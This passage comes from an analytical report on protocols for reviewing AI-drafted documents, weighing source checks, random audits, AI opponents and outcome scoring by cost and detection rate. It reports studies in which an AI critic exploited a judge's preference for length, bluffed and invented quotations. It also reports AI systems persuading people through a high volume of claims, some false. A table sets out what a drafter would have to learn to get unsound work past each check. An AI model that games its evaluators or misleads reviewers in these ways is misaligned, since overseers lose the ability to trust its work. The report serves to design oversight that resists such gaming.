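The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. The researchers think that without a restriction like this, training through debate will probably produce players that exploit the judge. They describe a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate while the critic increasingly won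 with spurious objections.

Three of the smaller results bear on how an office should use an opponent:

- The standard prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because its reward depended on the judge rejecting the solution. An opponent's incentives may therefore matter more than its instructions.
- When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic bluffed and invented quotations, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy nearly back to the level reached with the stronger judge, which supports giving drafters a right of reply.
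- In preliminary runs, critics that did not train alongside the solver gave no better results than having no critic. An office that installs one AI opponent and never updates it may find that drafters learn to get past it.

### Out-arguing champion debaters

The tricks that work on an AI judge may not work on people, but AI systems are also very good at persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most, an AI system or a person tried to change someone's opinion on a British policy issue. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000.

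The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a chat about something neutral, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. Debaters coached with the AI system that had beaten them still trailed by 4.1 points. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.6 raised more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did, again relative to a neutral chat. But five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

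The AI system's advantage over the coached debaters seems to come from volume. When the researchers held it to the debaters' speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than they did. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did. People also hardly noticed falsehoods, since the share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated with their feeling that the other party had lied (r = 0.05).

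An earlier study suggests that developers can make this worse. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that training made AI systems up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting up to 27%. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also reduced factual accuracy.

These results don't give a detection rate for technical review. A policy opinion has no right answer, and the participants had no particular reason to check what they read. They were also in a live conversation in which the AI system could respond to their doubts, whereas a reviewer reads a fixed text and can stop to check the source. The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points).

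Persuasion also works on questions that have right answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people took a quiz for a reward while Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a paid human argued for a particular answer. Claude was more persuasive than the humans whether its answer was right or wrong, so it raised accuracy when it argued for the right answer and lowered it when it argued for a wrong one. Quiz-takers are not expert reviewers, but the reward gave them a reason to want the right answer.

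Limiting length probably helps reviewers. A report packed with claims may persuade more people, and it takes longer to check. Word limits kept the critic from overwhelming the judge in the mathematics study, and limits on length and speed removed the AI systems' advantage over the debaters. An office could reasonably limit a report's length and its number of claims, as long as the drafter has room to explain anything complicated.

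### What a drafter would have to learn

The six protocols differ in what a drafter would have to learn to get an unsound document through.

| Protocol | What a drafter would have to learn | What makes that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Checking claims against sources | To mislead without making a false claim | Putting the document's implied claims on the list |
| Auditing a random few in depth | To support a false conclusion with records that survive inspection | Records that other people hold |
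| Appointing an opponent | To make flaws that the opponent misses or can't explain to the reviewer | An opponent who can search the records and keeps improving |
| Hiding style, author and result | To persuade through content alone | A plan that the office received before the work began |
| Keeping the drafter away from the scoring | To please reviewers in general instead of a particular one | Reviewers who can open the sources |
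| Scoring by later outcomes | To choose easy predictions or influence the measurement | Outcomes that the office chooses and outsiders measure |

A drafter also needs feedback to learn any of this, and the protocols differ greatly in how much they give. An automated claim checker could score thousands of drafts in a day, so a drafter with access to one can quickly learn what it misses. A deep audit of one report in ten gives a verdict much less often, and a reading test takes a year. Apart from any deterrent effect, the audit and the reading test are harder to learn to beat, partly because their results come too slowly and rarely for a drafter to practise on them.

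Keeping the drafter away from the scoring cuts off feedback more directly, but it only prevents the drafter from tailoring its work to a particular reviewer. A drafter that has learned what persuades most people doesn't need to know who will read the report. The AI systems that beat the debaters, for example, were talking to strangers.

Hiding style keeps a drafter from learning to persuade through style, which is probably the easiest thing to learn, but it can still learn to choose misleading content. A fixed format may not help much. In a test without a critic in the mathematics study, Kenton and colleagues made the solver set out its work in short numbered steps. Its accuracy peaked lower than with free-form solutions and then fell rapidly.

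A protocol can work even if it can be beaten, as long as sound work is the easier way to get a high score. In another test, the same researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers, then trained it to win the judge's approval as before. The solver soon stopped following the instruction, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as when it was trained without the instruction. The researchers suspect that solving the problems was easier than defending wrong answers.

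This works only if an honest drafter can score well. A drafter can do so on a mathematics problem by finding the right answer, but if the tutor doesn't work, no honest report can get the council to extend it. A drafter rewarded only for approval can then learn only to persuade. The council could avoid this by also giving high scores to sound reports of failure, much as journals promise to publish a registered report whatever the results.

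The office should also keep measuring its detection rate, because a figure from an early trial may no longer apply once someone has used the review's scores to select drafts or train drafters. Planting the same errors every year would not reveal a change in the rate, since drafters may have moved on to other flaws. Including some of the highest-scoring reports in the random deep audits would be more informative. If those are unsound more often than reports with middling scores, as in the example with 20 drafts, drafters have probably started to beat the review.

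## What a flaw caught costs under each protocol

Nobody seems to have tried all six protocols on the same documents, so any ranking of them by reviewer-hours rests on assumed rates. An office should check which of those rates determine the ranking before relying on it.

### What an ordinary review costs

Reviewers rarely time themselves, so most figures for how long a review takes come from memory. In *A billion-dollar donation*, Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021) found surveys with estimates of 5, 6 and 8.5 hours, and settled on 6. Other figures are lower, with a median of 4 hours for a first review in *Scientific sinkhole*, a survey of reviewers, and 3 hours at the three journals in *Examining uncertainty in journal peer reviewers’ recommendations*. The *BMJ* reviewers spent a little under two hours.

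To estimate the time spent on peer review in 2020, Aczel and colleagues assumed three reviews for every published article, two for every article rejected after review, and six hours per review. That gave 21.8 million reviews and 130.8 million hours, or about 65,000 people reviewing full time for 2,000 hours a year. At three hours per review, the total hours would be half as large. They valued American reviewers' time at $69 an hour, or about $415 per review.

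Submissions to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, more than tripled in five years, reaching 30,709 in 2026. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, assume three two-hour reviews per submission, which comes to about 184,000 hours, three quarters of them on papers that the conference rejected. But the number of reviews is a poor measure of how much checking reviewers did. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) counts 76,139 reviews of 19,525 submissions at ICLR 2026, and notes that estimating the workload properly would require data on reviewers' time and on what they had to verify.

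Reviewers' time can also be a small share of the total cost. In *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues (2026) surveyed people involved in four British funding schemes, of whom 11% replied. Applicants bore 89% of the cost of an application, reviewers 7% and panel members 4%. Requiring every drafter to supply another record could therefore cost more in total than an extra hour of review. AI drafting presumably lowers the drafter's costs but not the reviewer's.

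### Two hundred hours for a hundred reports

Suppose the council's review office receives 100 reports, of which 10 are unsound, and has 200 reviewer-hours. It considers four plans:

- **Read everything.** Reviewers spend two hours on each report.
- **Audit by lottery.** Auditors spend 20 hours on each of ten random reports, and the office accepts the rest unread.
- **Screen, then audit.** Reviewers spend one hour per report checking sources, then auditors spend 20 hours on each of the five most suspicious. The office rejects a report only if the audit finds it unsound.
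- **Read with a critique.** Reviewers spend about an hour and a half on each report, including time to check an AI opponent's objections. Auditors spend the remaining 40 hours on two random reports.

All the rates in the table are assumptions.

| Plan | Assumed rates | Unsound reports caught, of 10 | Sound reports rejected, of 90 | Hours per unsound report caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | Reading catches 30% of unsound reports and rejects 10% of sound ones | 3.0 | 9.0 | 67 |
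| Audit by lottery | An audit catches 90% and rejects 2% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 222 |
| Screen, then audit | The source check flags 40% of unsound reports and 10% of sound ones; audits as above | 1.4 | 0.1 | 144 |
| Read with a critique | Reading catches 38% and rejects 10%; audits as above | 3.9 | 8.9 | 51 |

The 30% comes from the rate at which *BMJ* reviewers detected single errors, so it suits a report with one fatal flaw. The extra eight points for the critique come from programming and logic tasks on which a critic helped the judge, and they may not carry over to reports. The other rates are guesses. The plan also assumes that reviewers detect flaws just as well when they read for less time. If the critique adds nothing, the plan catches about as many unsound reports as reading everything.

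### Which assumptions change the order

Screening before auditing does badly here because the source check flags too many sound reports. It flags four unsound reports and nine sound ones, so five audits drawn from those 13 cover about 1.5 unsound reports. Reading everything catches three, and for screening to match that, two thirds of the audited reports would have to be unsound. If the check wrongly flagged only 2% of sound reports, screening would catch 3.1. Doubling the check's detection rate to 80% while false flags stay at 10% would raise the catch to only 2.1.

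A false flag rate of 2% is hard to meet. If serious misreports are as common as in medical papers (8% of quotations) and reviewers check six sources per report, they will find at least one serious misreport in 39% of reports. The office should therefore flag a report only when correcting the misreport would change the report's conclusion.

A source check also can't flag an unsound report whose sources are all fine. If only three of the ten unsound reports depend on a bad source, even a perfect check would leave two of the five audits to be assigned at random, and the plan would catch about 2.8 of the ten.

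Reading everything would outperform the lottery by more if each report had several flaws, because a reviewer would be more likely to notice at least one. But if drafters learn to avoid the flaws that reviewers usually notice, the detection rate could fall to 10%. Reading everything would then catch one unsound report, about as many as the lottery.

Reading everything also rejects nine sound reports to catch three unsound ones. Screening before auditing is better than reading everything if rejecting a sound report does more than about 18% as much harm as accepting an unsound one. For the lottery, the threshold is about 24%. Rejecting a good reading programme could easily do that much harm. With a right of reply, the office would reject fewer sound reports, but the replies would use some of the 200 hours.

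The lottery has two benefits that the table leaves out. The first is that it helps estimate how common unsound reports are, though a single round gives only a rough estimate. If one of ten audited reports is unsound, the true share could plausibly be from under 1% to about 45%. If ten of 100 are unsound, the range narrows to roughly 5% to 18%.

The lottery's other benefit is deterrence. Reading everything lets seven unsound reports through and the lottery lets through 9.1, but the two would be equal if the threat of an audit reduced the number of unsound reports by about 23%. In Brazil, raising the risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points had nearly that large an effect, so a one-in-ten chance of an audit probably wouldn't be enough unless the penalties were heavier.

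### Spending hours where they can change the decision

An unsound report does little harm if the council would have turned it down anyway. Suppose the council can fund only 25 of the 100 projects. If reviewers spent half an hour on each report to pick the 30 most promising, that would take 50 hours and leave 150 hours for those 30, or five hours each. Persuasive but unsound reports would probably be among them.

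Arbuzov and colleagues simulated a more elaborate version for conferences. An AI system turns back papers that aren't ready, researchers with other submissions rank short summaries of the rest, and only the top 30% get three full reviews. This takes 3.4 expert hours per submission instead of 6. Papers that belong between the top 3% and the top 10% are accepted 95.5% of the time, compared with 74% under the usual system.

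These figures are about ranking papers, not detecting flaws. "Quality" in the simulation means whatever readers' judgements have in common, so a flaw that fools every reader would count in a paper's favour. The simulation leaves out the check that full reviewers are meant to make of whether the evidence supports the summary's claims. It also assumes that ranking a summary is as accurate as a full review, which nobody has measured.

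The simulation shows that a staged plan can depend heavily on its screening stage. The least time-consuming design that matched today's results needed two hours per submission. It accepted 63% of the papers that belonged in the top quarter, but only 56% when the readers' judgements were twice as noisy as assumed. With the same added noise, the recommended design fell from 81% to 75%, still well above today's 63%. An office that can't yet measure its screen's accuracy should probably allow enough reviewing time for a similar margin.

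### How little a judge might have to read

An opponent could save reviewers a lot of time by pointing them straight to the faulty step. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study how few bits, or yes-or-no values, a judge has to read to decide a debate correctly, a number they call the *debate query complexity*.

Suppose the project office claims a total for 1,000 test scores and writes down the running total after adding each child's score. The opponent says the total goes wrong at child 612. The reviewer checks that one addition and ignores the other 999.

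The general proof works the same way. One debater writes out the result of every step in a calculation of *m* simple logical steps. The other either accepts them all or names one that doesn't follow. The judge reads the number of that step, which takes log₂(*m*) bits, then its result and its two inputs, which take three more. The total is

log₂(*m*) + 3.

For a million steps, the judge reads about 23 bits, and doubling the length of the calculation adds only one. The judge can't read many fewer, because a question whose answer depends on all *n* bits of the input requires reading at least log₂(*n*) bits.

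These numbers don't convert into reviewer-hours. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so the opponent always finds the faulty step, but in an obfuscated argument nobody can find it. The judge must also be able to settle each step at once, whereas deciding whether volunteers' children are comparable with their classmates may take an afternoon. The researchers list as an open question whether debates between real language models need as few checks as the theory predicts.

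*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* has an example closer to document review. A drafter claims that most of the 99 papers in a field support an assumption. If the drafter lists 66 of them as supporting it, but fewer than 50 do, at least 17 of the entries are false. An opponent who opens one of the 66 at random has about a one-in-four chance of finding a false entry. Opening eight raises the chance to about 92% and takes 80 minutes at ten minutes per paper.

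If the drafter says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, the majority depends on every entry being true. To check them, the opponent would have to open all 50 papers, which takes more than eight hours. The protocol therefore lets the opponent win by showing that a single false entry would overturn the majority. A review office could likewise ask how many bad sources it would take to overturn a report's conclusion. If one or two would be enough, the office could make the drafter pay for the extra checking.

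### What a second check adds

Suppose one check catches 30% of flaws and another catches 40%. If they are independent, 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of flaws get past both, so together they catch 58%. Independence here means that a flaw one check misses is no harder than average for the other to find.

Real checks often miss the same flaws. Suppose half of all flaws are omissions that neither check can reveal. Checks that catch 30% and 40% of all flaws must then catch 60% and 80% of the other half. If they miss flaws in that half independently, together they catch 92% of it, or 46% of all flaws. In general, the combined rate for two such checks ranges from 40%, if the better check catches everything the other does, to 70%, if they never catch the same flaw. An office therefore gains more by pairing a source check with an opponent who searches the project's files than by having two people check the same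 sources.

False alarms accumulate too. If each check independently flags 10% of sound reports and the office rejects any report that either one flags, it rejects 19% of sound reports, or 17 of the 90 in the example. Rejecting only reports that both checks flag reduces this to about one report, but also reduces the detection rate to 12%. A better rule would be to send the report back when either check flags it, and reject it only if the drafter can't answer the objection.

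The office can test for shared blind spots by planting flaws and counting how many get past both checks. If the checks detect 30% and 40% of flaws and are independent, together they would miss 42%. If the office's checks miss 54%, as in the example with omissions, they are catching more of the same flaws than independent checks would, and the office is paying more per flaw caught than it expected.

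### Two reviewers with the same assistant

Two people who use the same AI assistant tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose the assistant points out 30% of the flaws in a report, and each reviewer independently finds 10% of the rest. One reviewer then catches 37%. A second reviewer with the same assistant raises the total to only 43%, while two fully independent reviewers who each caught 37% would reach 60%.

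Giving each reviewer a different assistant may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Forecasting errors also seem to be correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

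AI reviews also resemble one another. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) found that AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. This is another reason to give little weight to agreement between two AI reviewers, though it doesn't prove that they were wrong, since human scores are noisy.

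Conference reviews show similar changes. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) used a language model to list the problems raised in each review and match them across reviews of the same paper. He measured overlap as the number of shared problems divided by the number in the shorter list. At ICLR, average overlap rose from 12.0% in the 2026 reviews to 21.3% in the 2027 reviews. A third review added an average of 5.46 new problems, down from 6.12. If each review takes two hours, that is about 22 minutes of the third reviewer's time per new problem, up from 20.

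The increase is small, and many of the problems were probably minor. The cause is also uncertain. Two reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written overlapped 4.5 points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper, but overlap also rose among unflagged reviews. Some reviewers who weren't flagged may have used AI without leaving a trace in the text. Gusev had other language models check the matching, but not people.

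An office that wants two opinions should have at least one reviewer write down a verdict before seeing any AI output. That takes no extra hours if the reviewer was going to read the report anyway.

### The six protocols side by side

The delay a review causes can matter as much as the hours of work it takes. A review takes a few hours, but *When peer review drags on* cites a study of 57 health policy journals whose median times from submission to publication ranged from 35 to 353 days, much of it waiting. *Discovery Stack Pilot demonstrates the feasibility and outcomes* describes a trial of a new review process in which most reviewers kept to the timetable and a few late reviews caused the delays. If each reviewer has an independent 10% chance of being late, a report with three reviewers has a 27% chance of waiting for at least one of them. An AI critique avoids this problem, although a reviewer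 still has to check it.

The table's times for checking a critique and recording a forecast are guesses, and its evidence ratings are judgements about how well the evidence supports using each protocol on AI-drafted documents.

| Protocol | Reviewer time | Delay | Flaws it catches best | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking claims against sources | About 10 minutes per source; two hours for the dozen that matter most | Hours to days | Invented and misreported sources | Good on how common these flaws are; moderate on how well people catch them |
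| Auditing a random few in depth | About 20 hours to reproduce a paper; 50 to 150 person-days to audit a municipality | Days to weeks | Omitted results, false data, errors in code | Good on deterrence in public spending; indirect for documents |
| Appointing an opponent | Perhaps half an hour to check a short critique | Minutes with an AI opponent; days if the drafter replies | Invalid inferences and faulty methods; omissions if the opponent can search the records | Moderate and mixed; mostly from questions with known answers |
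| Hiding style, author and result | Minutes to remove names; longer to check a rewrite | Little, unless the office needs a plan before the work begins | None directly; it reduces leniency towards polish, reputation and good news | Good that these sway scores; weak that hiding them exposes more flaws |
| Keeping the drafter away from the scoring | Little per document, plus repeat checks on a sample | Little | Slanted evidence and lenient verdicts | One strong field experiment, on pollution audits, which tested several changes together |
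| Scoring by later outcomes | Minutes to record a forecast, plus the cost of measuring the result | Months to years | Flaws that make a prediction fail | Moderate for forecasts of replication; weak for drafters' behaviour |
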